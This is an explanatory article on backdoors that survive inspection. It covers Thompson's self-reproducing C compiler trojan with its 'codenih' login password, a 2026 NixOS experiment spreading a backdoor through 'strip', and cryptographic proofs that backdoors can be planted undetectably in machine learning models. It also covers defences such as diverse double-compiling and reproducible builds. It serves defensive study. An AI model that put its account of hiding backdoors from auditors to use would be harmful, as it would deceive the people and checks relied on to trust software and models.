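# Self-reproducing compiler backdoors and undetectable backdoors in machine learning models

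## Programs, model weights and what an auditor can inspect

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a program or a machine learning model. Ordinary use does not reveal it, but a person who holds a secret can trigger it. Two pieces of work describe backdoors that survive close inspection. In 1983 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a C compiler whose source code was clean but which put a backdoor into programs it built and into each new copy of itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that whoever trains certain models can plant a backdoor in them that no efficient test detects. Both bear on whether the people who use a program or model, almost none of whom built it, can establish by inspection that it has no backdoor.

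### Source code, binaries and compilers

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C that other programmers can read. A processor cannot run this text, so a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of numeric instructions that the processor can run. The translation discards most of what makes source code readable, including comments, variable names and much of the structure, so an auditor who has the choice reads the source. Her findings apply to the binary only if the compiler translated the source faithfully.

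The compiler is also a program, with its own source code and binary. Many compilers are self-hosting, which means they are written in the language they translate. A self-hosting C compiler is written in C, so building it requires an existing C compiler binary. The first version therefore has to be built another way. Niklaus Wirth wrote the first Pascal compiler in Fortran. At MIT in 1962, Tim Hart and Mike Levin ran their Lisp compiler inside an existing Lisp interpreter (a program that executes source code directly) until it could compile its own source. After that, each version's binary compiles the next version's source.

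Each compiler binary comes from two inputs, its source code and an earlier compiler binary, which came from its own source and a still earlier binary, and so on back to the first. An auditor who reads every line of the current source has therefore inspected only one of the two inputs. But the source gives her a human-written description of what the binary should do, and she can compare the binary with it.

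### Weights and where they come from

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with a simple nonlinear function between one layer and the next. The architecture fixes the order of these operations, and the weights are the numbers the network multiplies by. A training program sets the weights, so nobody writes them by hand. It usually starts by drawing every weight at random, which is called random initialisation. It then adjusts the weights by gradient descent, repeatedly working out which small change to each weight would reduce the error on a set of examples and making those changes. Some methods leave the first layer at its random values and train only the later layers, and these methods are important in the proofs about backdoors.

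Training takes data, hardware and expertise, so many organisations pay someone else to do it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that only a few laboratories produce foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products build. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the risk with a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and returns a decision. The bank can easily check its accuracy by running it on records set aside for testing and counting the mistakes, but this reveals little about inputs that rarely occur. Snoogle could build the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval, and could then sell that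 change to applicants.

If the bank wanted to inspect a program, it could ask for the source code. Model weights have no human-written source to compare them with. The nearest equivalent is the training data, the training code and the random numbers used in training, but nobody can work out from these what any given weight should be without running the training. Two honest runs with different random numbers will also produce different weights, and both sets will be correct.

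An auditor can instead ask whether the weights look like a typical product of honest training. This requires a reference distribution, which gives the probability of each clean model. If the weights are drawn directly from a known random distribution, that distribution is the reference, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describes it as a natural null hypothesis for a detection test. For trained weights, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) calls describing the distribution analytically an open problem. An auditor of an ordinary trained network therefore has no exact reference to compare it with, and anyone trying to prove that a backdoor in such a network is undetectable lacks one too.

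### Backdoors, triggers and the aims of an audit

The trigger is the input, or the change to an input, that sets off a backdoor. In a login program, it might be a password known only to the programmer. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the traditional trigger in image classifiers as a fixed pattern that a network learns easily, such as a modified patch of pixels.

For classifiers with two possible outputs, Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor more exactly as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, trains a classifier and returns it with a secret key. The second, Activate, takes any input and the key and returns a new input, within a fixed small distance of the original, on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. In some constructions the change is the same for every input, while in others the holder of the key computes a different change for each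 input. The key distinguishes a backdoor from an adversarial example, which is a slightly altered input that a model happens to get wrong and that anyone might discover.

An auditor may want to learn that a backdoor exists, to find its trigger, or to make it harmless. It is easy to run these together, but success at one does not bring the others:

- She may learn that a backdoor exists and still lack the trigger. In one of the 2022 constructions a reader of the network could well notice the added machinery, yet no efficient procedure computes an input that sets it off.
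- She may find a trigger and still not know whether anyone planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues study networks in which the backdoor lets its holder alter an input substantially while the output barely moves. Honestly trained networks of the same type also contain such pairs of inputs, though no efficient algorithm can find them. An auditor who somehow came upon a pair would have a working trigger and no evidence of tampering.
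- She may make a backdoor harmless without ever learning that it was there, for instance by adding random noise to every input and averaging the model's answers. This works if the noise is large compared with the change that the trigger makes.

In the cryptographic literature, "undetectable" means only that an auditor cannot tell that a backdoor exists. A proof of undetectability does not show whether she could disable it.

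### Distinguishers and their advantage

Cryptographers make the word exact by means of a guessing game. A referee either trains a model honestly or plants a backdoor in it, with equal probability, and passes the result to an algorithm called a distinguisher. The distinguisher outputs 1 for "backdoored" or 0 for "clean". Any test that an auditor could run counts as a distinguisher, including an accuracy check, a scan of the weights for odd statistics, or a method that nobody has invented yet. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

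$$\text{advantage} = \bigl|\Pr[\text{output } 1 \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{output } 1 \mid \text{honest}]\bigr|$$

An advantage of 0 means the distinguisher's output is no better than a guess, and an advantage of 1 means it is always right (after swapping the two labels, if it was always wrong). With an advantage of 0.01, it is right 50.5% of the time. An accuracy check is itself a distinguisher, so a model with an undetectable backdoor must have essentially the same accuracy on ordinary data as an honestly trained model.

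Versions of the game differ in what the distinguisher can access. With black-box access it can submit inputs and observe outputs, roughly as a customer does when using a model over the internet. With white-box access it also receives the architecture and all the weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues give it the training data as well. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, because anyone who has the weights can run the model and repeat every black-box test. The terms "black-box" and "white-box" refer here to the auditor's access, though in much of the other work on backdoors they refer to the attacker's.

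How useful a given advantage is to the auditor depends on how many samples the auditor gets. Suppose, for example, that a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. The best test is to count the heads and call the coin biased if the count is above the midpoint between the expected counts for the two cases.

| Tosses | Answer "biased" if heads number | Fair coin judged biased | Biased coin judged biased | Advantage |
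|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 51% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 51 or more | 46% | 54% | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | more than 5,050 | 16% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 40,000 | more than 20,200 | 2% | 98% | 0.95 |

Telling the two coins apart reliably takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses for a bias of ε, which is 10,000 here. More precisely, *Advice Coins for Classical and Quantum Computation* (2011) gives log(1/δ)/ε² tosses, up to a constant factor, as necessary and sufficient for an error probability of at most δ. If the two coins stand for honest and backdoored training, each toss is a whole model, so an auditor who has received one model has only one toss.

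### Statistical and computational indistinguishability

Every distinguisher might fail either because honest and backdoored models follow almost the same distribution, or because their distributions differ a lot in a way that no feasible computation can detect.

The statistical version uses total variation distance, also called statistical distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each possible outcome. For a single toss of the two coins, it is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01, which is exactly the advantage in the first row of the table. *Pseudorandom Generators* (Haitner, 2011) states that, in general, the distance equals the best advantage any algorithm can achieve, however slow it is. If the distance between honest and backdoored models is close to zero, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, and more computing power will not help an auditor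 detect it.

The distance can be close to zero without being zero. Bogdanov and colleagues consider networks whose first layer compresses n input numbers into m, and plant a backdoor at a distance of about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If n is ten thousand times m, the distance is about 0.01, and inspecting one model is about as informative as one toss of the coin above. An auditor with one model therefore has almost no evidence, but one who could collect many thousands of independently backdoored models from the same trainer might, in principle, build a case.

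Computational indistinguishability is a weaker condition, requiring only that every efficient distinguisher has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a security parameter n, a number that sets the scale of the secret and of the model. "Negligible" means that the advantage eventually falls below every inverse polynomial (1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on) as n grows, so 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n is not. The definition is this strict so that an auditor cannot make up for a negligible advantage by gathering more samples. If the coin's bias were 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, detecting it reliably would take around 2²⁰⁰ tosses.

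Two distributions can be far apart statistically and still pass this test. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a program that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random. If it stretches 128 bits to 256, it can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings. An algorithm with unlimited time could list all of these outputs and check whether a given string is among them. A truly random string would be on the list with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸, so the algorithm's advantage would be almost exactly 1. But the list is far too long for any real computer, and efficient algorithms have no usable advantage against a good generator. The lecture notes *Indistinguishability and Pseudo-Randomness* describe such distributions as not even close, but impossible for a distinguisher of limited power to tell apart. The white-box backdoors of 2022 are undetectable in this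 computational sense.

### What it means to rest on a hardness assumption

Nobody knows how to prove that problems of this kind have no efficient algorithm, so cryptographers prove a conditional statement instead, by a method called reduction. They show that anyone who had an efficient distinguisher could use it to solve some well-studied problem efficiently. Under the hardness assumption, which is that this well-studied problem has no efficient solution, no efficient distinguisher can exist.

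Several of the assumptions behind model backdoors concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space of many dimensions. One lattice problem is to decide, given a description of the grid and a length, whether the smallest distance between any two grid points is below that length or well above it. A sketch on paper is enough to solve this in two dimensions, but no known method solves it efficiently in hundreds of dimensions. For one of their constructions, Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of two lattice problems is hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers have examined such assumptions closely because encryption meant to withstand quantum computers also relies on them. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) conclude that no statistical defence can help auditors detect such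 a backdoor unless the assumption is false.

That guarantee is strong but limited. It describes what happens as n grows, so estimating how much work detection would take for a model of a particular size requires a separate analysis. It also covers only the difficulty of distinguishing models made with the exact construction in the proof from models trained with the exact method the proof names.

An auditor may want to detect a backdoor or to find its trigger, and it also matters which of these an assumption prevents. The backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues is statistically undetectable, and would remain so even if every lattice assumption were false. Their assumption is needed to stop anyone else from finding the trigger, which an exhaustive search would find given unlimited time. A backdoor of Thompson's kind needs no such assumption. The extra instructions are in the compiler's binary,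 where a patient auditor with tools she has reason to trust could read them.

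## How a compiler backdoor copies itself into new compilers

### A trap door that survives recompilation

Thompson got the idea from a report on Multics, an operating system for large computers that many people used at once. Karger and Schell wrote the report for the US Air Force in 1974 and reprinted it with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (2002). They had broken into Multics in several ways, and they also wanted to know how an intruder could keep his access after the maintainers fixed the flaw that let him in. They concluded that he could leave a trap door, an older term for a backdoor.

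The best place to hide a trap door was in a binary, because someone who read only the source would not see it. But the trap door disappeared as soon as anyone recompiled that part of the system, so maintainers could remove every trap door of this kind by recompiling everything at regular intervals. The Pentagon's contract for Multics required the manufacturer, Honeywell, to deliver the source code so that the Pentagon could do this.

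Karger and Schell then described a trap door that would survive a complete recompilation. The developers of Multics had written most of its privileged core in the programming language PL/I. An intruder could alter the PL/I compiler so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled part of the core, and recompiling the core would then put the trap door back. The alteration could also survive recompiling the compiler, which was itself written in PL/I, because the altered binary could detect when it was compiling its own source and repeat the alteration in the new copy.

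They did not build this trap door. They estimated that it would cost perhaps five times as much as the attacks they had carried out, because it requires detailed knowledge of the compiler. Those attacks took 257 hours of work and $1,560 of computer time in total, so even if the estimate refers to that total, the trap door would take less than 1,300 hours. They added that a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times the original costs nominal.

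They did show that a manufacturer could pass on a trap door without noticing. They put a disarmed one, a single instruction away from being harmful, into the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell shipped it to the Pentagon. Their report hinted at it, but no one found it until about a year after publication, during a security audit at General Motors, where it had returned an odd error.

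### Thompson's three stages

Thompson built the compiler version for Unix and described it in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. In the printed text, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), he credited the idea to an "unknown Air Force document" and asked readers to help him identify it. Karger and Schell gave him a copy. Thompson explained the attack in three stages. The first two are harmless programming exercises, and the third combines them into the attack.

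**A program that prints itself.** The exercise is to write a program whose output is an exact copy of its own source. It looks impossible at first, because a program that prints a text has to contain that text, so this one would have to contain itself, including the copy inside it, and so on without end. The solution is to store one piece of text and use it twice. The same trick works in English:

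> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Thompson wrote a C program that prints its own source code. The program stores most of its source as a list of character codes, which it prints once as numbers and once as ordinary text. Together, the two make up the whole source. Thompson pointed out two properties that he would need later. Such a program is easy for another program to write, and it can contain any amount of extra material, which it reproduces along with the rest.

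**A compiler binary can contain information that is not in its source.** C programmers type `\n` in a piece of text for the newline character, which has the code 10. The compiler has to replace `\n` with 10, but its source does not have to contain that number. Because the compiler is itself a C program, its source can give `\n` as the value of `\n`, and the existing compiler binary fills in 10 when it compiles that line.

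Thompson then considered adding a new symbol, `\v`, for the vertical tab. He could not yet use `\v` in the compiler's source to define itself, because the existing binary would reject it as an error. He first had to write the number 11 in the source, compile it and install the result as the official compiler. He could then replace the 11 with `\v`. The source no longer contains the number, but every later compiler has it because each binary passes it to the next. Thompson called this as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

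**Two rules for recognising source code.** The attack puts malicious instructions where the number 11 was. Thompson gave the compiler two rules:

- The login rule applies when the compiler's input matches a pattern from the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords. The compiler then produces a `login` that accepts either the user's real password or one fixed password that Thompson knew.
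- The compiler rule applies when the input matches a pattern from the compiler's own source. The compiler then inserts both rules into the new compiler.

With only the login rule, Thompson would have had to leave that rule in the compiler's source, where even a casual reader would have become suspicious. The compiler rule removes that need, but it must also insert its own code, so Thompson needed a self-reproducing program.

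Thompson could compile the altered source once with an ordinary compiler and install the result as the official binary. He could then delete both rules from the source. The table shows the process, with file sizes that Cox (2023) reported in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* after running Thompson's original code.

| Generation | Source | Compiler used | Size of the new binary | Infected? |
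|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clean | Clean | 10,724 bytes | No |
| 1 | Clean source plus the two rules | Generation 0 | 12,918 bytes | Yes |
| | *The attacker installs generation 1 and deletes the rules from the source* | | | |
| 2 | Clean | Generation 1 | 12,918 bytes | Yes |
| 3 | Clean | Generation 2 | 12,918 bytes | Yes |

Only generation 1 has source code that would reveal the attack. Generations 2 and 3 are both compiled from the clean source. The binaries of generations 1 and 2 differ in six bytes, because the compiler records the name of the source file and Cox gave the altered file a different name. The binaries of generations 2 and 3 are identical, so an auditor who suspected generation 2 and used it to recompile the clean source would get a binary that matched the installed one.

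The infected binaries are about a fifth larger than the clean one. She would notice this if she had a clean binary for comparison, but she has none if every compiler on her system descends from generation 1. An attack in which a build tool copies a backdoor into later versions of itself, even though their source is clean, is now called a trusting-trust attack, after the title of the lecture.

### What the original code looks like

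In March 2023, after a talk at a Linux conference, Thompson said that he still had the code and that nobody had ever asked for it. Russ Cox, a programmer who works on the Go language, saw the recording that September and asked. Thompson sent him 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares the code for use. The files are dated June 1975, more than eight years before the lecture. Cox ran the code in an emulator of Sixth Edition Unix, the version from that period.

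Thompson's backdoor needs little code because it only edits source text and doesn't work on the compiler's internal representation of a program. The compiler reads its input one line at a time, and Thompson's code checks each line before the compiler translates it. If the line is the one in `login` that encrypts the password the user typed, the code adds a few instructions to the end of it that make the password "codenih" work for any existing account.

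The compiler rule requires three particular lines of the compiler's source to appear in order, and the code counts the matches. One of the lines is ordinary enough that it might occur in other programs, so the code ignores it unless a more distinctive line has already appeared. At two of the matches, the code inserts calls to its own functions. When the compiler reaches the end of the file, the code adds the functions themselves, using the method of the first stage. Its whole text is stored inside it as a list of character codes, and it prints parts of the list as numbers and parts as ordinary text. The rest of the compiler then translates the enlarged file as it would any other.

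The compiler had an option to print the source at an intermediate step instead of compiling it, which would have displayed the inserted lines. Thompson therefore made the backdoor code do nothing when someone uses that option.

Cox installed the infected compiler, rebuilt both the compiler and `login` from clean source, and logged in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih". He then wrote a similar backdoor for the modern Go compiler. This backdoor made a program written to print "hello, world" print a different message. It was still there after he restored the clean source and rebuilt the compiler from it.

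### How colleagues at Bell Labs came across it

The infected compiler left Thompson's own machine at least once, when a Bell Labs group called the Programmer's Workbench (PWB) took a copy. Members of the group noticed something wrong. People who were at Bell Labs have described what happened, but only more than forty years later, and they disagree on an important point.

The usual story comes from a 2021 exchange on a Unix history mailing list. McIlroy (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalled that someone at PWB had spotted an experimental compiler on the research machine and taken it, probably to see what was new. Thompson (2021) replied that the compiler grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it and by another when they recompiled it again, which he attributed to a bug of his own. They experimented until they broke the self-reproducing part, but he was not sure they ever realised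 what they had found.

This is a first-hand account from the person who wrote the code, but nobody can check it against the program. The version Cox ran does not grow, and Thompson told Cox that he had not saved the faulty one. Cox thinks the code added a stray zero to the end of its stored text at each compilation. He also corrects the account by noting that Unix rounded binaries up to an even number of bytes, so the file would have grown by two bytes at every second compilation.

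John Mashey, who worked at PWB, remembered it differently in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Mashey* (2018). He thought it was his officemate who noticed a function name in the compiler's binary and could not find the function in the source. Mashey then logged on to Thompson's machine and found the code. In Mashey's account, the group knew what it had found, whereas Thompson said in 2023 that they had not found out what it was.

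Mashey correctly remembered at least one detail that can be checked: he placed the backdoor in the C preprocessor, the part of the compiler that handles source text before translation, and Thompson's code operates there. The two clues are also compatible, since a group puzzled by a growing file might well have looked inside it. It seems safe to accept that PWB had the infected compiler and that the backdoor did not last there, but it is unclear whether the group understood it. *Trusting Trust*, an undated set of notes, adds that PWB broke the chain by accident when it recompiled the compiler from assembly language, but neither Thompson nor Mashey mentions this in these recollections.

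According to one rumour, the backdoor also reached BBN, a company outside Bell Labs, where someone used it to log in as "kt". Thompson told Cox that this could not have happened. The code does not fit the rumour well either, because it adds a password to existing accounts rather than creating new ones. *That Time Ken Thompson Wrote a Backdoor into the C Compiler* (2025) quotes a 2011 email in which Thompson wrote that he had built the compiler but not distributed it. That is consistent with the PWB story only if he did not count a copy taken by another group at Bell Labs.

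In both versions, the clue was in the binary, either its size or a name inside it. Someone who read only the source would have had no reason to be suspicious. But the binary grew only because of a mistake in the backdoor.

### The compiler has to recognise its own source

Thompson's attack can fail even without a mistake. The infected compiler inserts the backdoor into the next compiler only if that compiler's source text matches patterns the attacker fixed in advance. Maintainers keep changing the source, and the attacker cannot update the patterns without getting a new binary installed. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* that a large enough change could stop the backdoor from spreading without exposing it.

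In the code that Cox published, the result depends on which line a maintainer changes. If she rewords either of the first two lines that the code checks, it inserts nothing into the new compiler, and she never learns that the old one had a backdoor. If she rewords only the third, the old compiler inserts a call to a function but doesn't add the function itself. The build should then stop with an error that names the missing function, which would give her good reason to investigate.

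Much smaller details can also prevent infection. The same code could not have infected the compiler of the previous Unix edition, from June 1974, because that edition's preprocessor handled only files that began with the character `#`, and the compiler's own source file did not begin with one.

An attacker could choose looser patterns, which would survive more edits to the compiler's source code but would also be more likely to match unrelated programs. Inserting compiler code into those programs would break them and draw attention. Whether the patterns are strict or loose, the attacker has to guess how other people will write the compiler in future.

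### A tool that never reads source code

Thompson said in his lecture that he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, a loader, or even processor microcode. Malka and colleagues tested this idea in July 2026 with `strip`, a simpler tool that removes information from finished binaries, including function names of the kind Mashey remembered. It does not compile anything or read source code.

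They worked with NixOS, a version of Linux whose maintainers publish a recipe for building each program from source. The builds start from a bootstrap seed, a set of about twenty ready-made programs that includes a C compiler, a command shell and `strip`. The build system uses these programs to build new versions of the basic tools, then uses the new tools to build them again. After several stages, it has the standard set of tools that it uses to build everything else. By default, it runs `strip` on each package after compiling it.

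An altered `strip` can therefore copy a backdoor into its own replacement. When the build system makes a new `strip`, an unaltered compiler translates clean source into a clean binary. The old `strip` then processes that binary, as it does every other binary, and can add the backdoor to it. The new `strip` replaces the old one and does the same to the next version.

Malka and colleagues call this link between one copy of a tool and the next the successor edge. In Thompson's attack, it is the step at which the compiler compiles its own source. They give three conditions that a tool must meet to carry an attack of this kind:

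1. The build has to rely on a ready-made copy of the tool before it builds the tool from source.
2. An earlier copy of the tool has to modify the newly built copy.
3. The modified copy has to do the same job in later builds.

They checked these conditions against close to forty utilities that the NixOS build process runs directly. Some of the results:

| Tool | Task during a build | Ready-made copy in the seed | Modifies its own successor | Successor repeats the task |
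|---|---|---|---|---|
| `strip` | Removes information from finished binaries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `patchelf` | Adjusts finished binaries so that they find their libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `install`, `cp` | Copy finished binaries into place | Yes | Depends on the package | Depends on the package |
| `make` | Runs the build commands | Yes | No | No |
| `sed`, `patch` | Edit source text | Yes | No | No |
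| `tar`, `gzip` | Handle archives | Yes | No | No |

`install` and `cp` count as possible carriers because a tampered version of either could change a file while copying it. Tools such as `make` and `tar` are also in the seed, but they do not normally rewrite finished programs.

For the experiment, Malka and colleagues assumed an attacker who can replace one program in the seed but cannot change any recipe or source code. They put an altered `strip` in the seed and built the complete graphical installer for NixOS, which contains 3,799 programs that a user can start. The altered `strip` added code that printed a fixed message when a program started. The message stood in for what a real attacker might do, such as steal passwords.

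Every package built successfully. Of the 3,791 programs that a user can start from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build recipe turns `strip` off. The infected programs were written in several languages, including C, Rust and Go, whereas an infected C compiler can directly affect only the programs it compiles. The team also ran the NixOS tests for the graphical system, which simulate a person using the desktop and installing NixOS from scratch, and none failed.

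The final set of tools was infected even though it no longer referred to the seed. An auditor who listed everything the finished system needs to run would therefore not find the file that had started the infection. Changing the source of `strip` would not have interrupted the chain, as a source change could have with Thompson's compiler, because the added code only checked whether it was running under the name `strip`.

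These results show how far such a backdoor can spread, but they are weaker evidence of how well it could hide. Malka and colleagues kept the added code silent during builds so that it would not disturb any tests, but they deliberately made it easy to find otherwise, with a message revealing its presence and a labelled part in each file. They also infected every program they could in order to measure the backdoor's reach. They argue that a real attacker could let the backdoor pass only from one `strip` to the next, perhaps for years, until it reached the intended target. They did not test how long such a version would go unnoticed.

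They also note that their prototype handles only certain kinds of executable file, and not shared libraries or programs for other types of processor. They tested only one version of the NixOS package collection, and other Linux distributions start from different seeds and may not run `strip` by default. The experiment also begins with the altered file already in the seed. A real attacker would have to get it there, for instance by breaking into the machine that publishes the seed or persuading the maintainers to accept a new one.

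Rebuilding the compiler with an independent second compiler, the best-known check against Thompson's attack, would not help either. Both builds would use the same `strip`, so both of the binaries being compared would contain the backdoor.

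## Checking a compiler by rebuilding it

An infected compiler reproduces itself exactly, so an auditor learns nothing by using it to rebuild its own clean source. Building the source once with a different compiler isn't enough either, because two clean compilers produce different instructions for the same program, and the new binary would differ from the installed one even without tampering. In 1998 Henry Spencer, a Unix programmer, suggested in a short online post that compiling twice would give a meaningful comparison. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) named the method, proved when it works and tried it on four compilers.

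### Compiling twice

In the simplest case, the makers of a compiler built it with a copy of itself that came from the same source. The auditor has the installed binary, which she suspects, along with its source and a second compiler from somewhere else. She then takes three steps:

1. She compiles the source with the second compiler, which gives her a stage-1 binary.
2. She runs the stage-1 binary and has it compile the same source again, which gives her a stage-2 binary.
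3. She compares the stage-2 binary with the suspect one, bit for bit.

The stage-1 binary will look nothing like the suspect binary because a different compiler generated its instructions, but the stage-2 binary should match the suspect binary. Wheeler explains this with a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. A compiler is also a program, and its output is a binary. If the auditor repeated step 1 with another company's compiler, she would get a different stage-1 binary, perhaps a slower one. Both stage-1 binaries would still implement the same source, which determines the instructions to produce for each line of C, so they must produce the same bytes when given the same text to compile.

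Thompson's compiler can serve as an example, with the file sizes that Cox reported. Suppose that an auditor of that system had found an unrelated C compiler that could build the source:

| | Suspect is clean | Suspect is infected | Suspect is infected and the second compiler carries the same attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect binary | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Suspect rebuilds itself from clean source | Identical copy | Identical copy | Identical copy |
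| Stage-1 binary | Different bytes, no backdoor | Different bytes, no backdoor | Different bytes, backdoor |
| Stage-2 binary | 10,724 bytes | 10,724 bytes | 12,918 bytes |
| Stage 2 compared with suspect | Identical | Different | Identical |

The suspect compiler builds neither stage, so it cannot infect them. The check fails only in the last column, where the second compiler inserts the same backdoor.

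Many compilers come from an older version or a different compiler, which Wheeler calls the parent. The auditor then compiles the parent's source in step 1 and the suspect's source in step 2. Write c(s, X) for the binary that compiler X produces from source s. Let A be the suspect binary, s_A its source, s_P the parent's source, T the second compiler, and G the compiler that originally built the parent. Then

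$$\text{stage 2} = c(s_A,\, c(s_P,\, T)) \qquad \text{and, if its makers built it honestly,} \qquad A = c(s_A,\, c(s_P,\, G)).$$

The two expressions differ only in the innermost compiler. T and G affect how the parent's instructions are arranged, but not what the parent does when it compiles s_A.

### What the proof assumes

Wheeler wrote his proof in formal logic, used an automated prover to find the steps and had a separate program check them. In the main argument, if T translates s_P accurately, the stage-1 binary behaves as s_P specifies. If s_P also specifies a compiler that translates s_A accurately, the stage-2 binary does exactly what s_A specifies. A suspect binary identical to the stage-2 binary must do the same.

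This argument holds even if the compiler is not deterministic, meaning that it can give different outputs for the same input. Determinism matters for a separate proof that an honestly built compiler will always pass. A match shows that the binary corresponds to its source, provided that T is sound, but a mismatch could be caused by either an attack or a mistake such as using the wrong version of a library.

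A compiler may not be deterministic if it uses random numbers, sorts items by memory address, or writes the current time into the binary. As a basic test, the auditor can compile the same file twice and compare the results. Only the parent compiler has to be deterministic, and only when it compiles the suspect's source. The second compiler's output can vary between runs, because the comparison depends only on what that output does.

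She also needs the right source, including the build settings and the parent compiler's source. A match does not show that this source is harmless, so she still has to read it. Reading only the current version may not be enough. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which someone adds a backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. The version 2 binary then inserts the backdoor when it compiles the clean source of version 3. The safest remedy he gives is to repeat the check on every release before anyone compiles with it.

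The second compiler only has to translate this one source accurately, which is a weaker requirement than Wheeler's term "trusted" might suggest. It may have bugs, and it may even put backdoors into other programs. The same applies to the computer that runs the check and to the program that compares the files.

Wheeler argues in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that the auditor uses the second compiler as a check on the first, so an attacker has to subvert both in the same way. This is his answer to the objection that she has only moved her trust from one compiler to another. She can choose the second compiler after the attack has taken place, write one herself, or repeat the check with several. An old compiler is a good choice if she can establish that her copy is old, since its makers could hardly have prepared an attack on software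 that did not yet exist.

This helps the defender, but the size of the advantage depends on how many unrelated compilers can build the source. For a large compiler, there may be few. Wheeler tried several releases of GCC, the GNU project's compiler, and found that Intel's compiler could not easily build versions 3.4.4, 4.0.4 or 4.1.2.

Another objection is based on experiments in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written independently to the same specification tend to fail on the same inputs. Two compilers might likewise share a mistake, and the check would miss it. But a trusting-trust attack requires deliberate and rather intricate code, so two compilers are very unlikely to acquire the same attack by accident. The experiments seem more relevant to ordinary bugs than to planted backdoors.

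### Trials on four compilers

Wheeler first tried the method in 2005 on the Tiny C Compiler, tcc, with GCC as the second compiler. The binaries did not match, and he traced the difference to two faults in tcc. The compiler mistranslated a construct in its own source, so a copy of tcc built by tcc used six-byte instructions in places where a copy built by GCC used three-byte ones. It also stored certain ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes and left the last two with whatever values they already had. After he rewrote the affected lines, the binaries matched for both the compiler and its library.

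Wheeler next needed a compiler with a known attack, so he used two small Lisp compilers that Goerigk had written. One was correct, and the other was corrupted so that it treated a login program differently and copied the corruption into new copies of itself. Both compiled an ordinary test program correctly, and each reproduced itself when it compiled the clean source. The stage-2 binary was identical to the correct compiler and different from the corrupted one. The differences included code that compared the compiler's input with a login program.

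To test whether the method would work on a large compiler, Wheeler applied it to GCC. He wanted to check the binary supplied with Fedora, a Linux distribution, but Fedora had not recorded enough about how that binary was built, so he built his own from the source of GCC 3.0.4 and used Intel's compiler for the check. GCC wrote the name of a working directory into its binary, so both builds had to use the same directory name. The results still differed. After a long search, he found that GCC's build process did not recompile one library in the later stage, contrary to its documentation, so the finished compiler contained output from two different compilers. Once he corrected the process, the results were identical bit for bit.

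These trials show that the check can expose an attack and can handle a compiler of industrial size, but no single trial showed both. The corrupted compiler was small, and Wheeler already knew it was corrupted. He had built the GCC binary himself, and he excluded the assembler, linker, standard library and operating system from the test. The GCC result therefore doesn't show whether the copies of GCC that people were using were corrupted.

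Wheeler describes only one use outside his own work as a real-world application, the check of GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter from which developers build other software. Its developers rebuilt it on three Linux distributions (GNU Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. Every build produced the same binary. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because three of the checks used versions of the same compiler and the distributions share many components, including the Linux kernel.

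### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's difficulty with Fedora was common. Even when a software publisher releases both its source and its binary, outsiders who build the source may get a slightly different binary. A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same source, tools and settings always gives a bit-for-bit identical binary. Diverse double-compiling depends on this property, but reproducible builds are also useful on their own, for programs of every kind.

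Reproducible builds let outsiders check the publisher's build machine. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, malware altered a source file during the build, after the compiler had started. The binary that the company shipped was therefore compromised even though its stored source was clean. If the build had been reproducible, someone who repeated it on an uninfected machine would have got a different binary and had a reason to investigate.

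Most of the work of making builds reproducible is removing small, accidental differences between them. The Debian project names embedded dates and unsorted lists among the usual causes. Developers of build tools have agreed on a setting, `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH`, that gives programs a fixed date to use instead of the current time. The developers of Steel Bank Common Lisp, a Lisp compiler, had to sort the results of set operations because different Lisp systems returned the elements in different orders. Debian and Fedora both have projects to make their packages reproducible, and Yocto, which builds Linux systems for embedded devices, automatically checks that each of its builds is reproducible.

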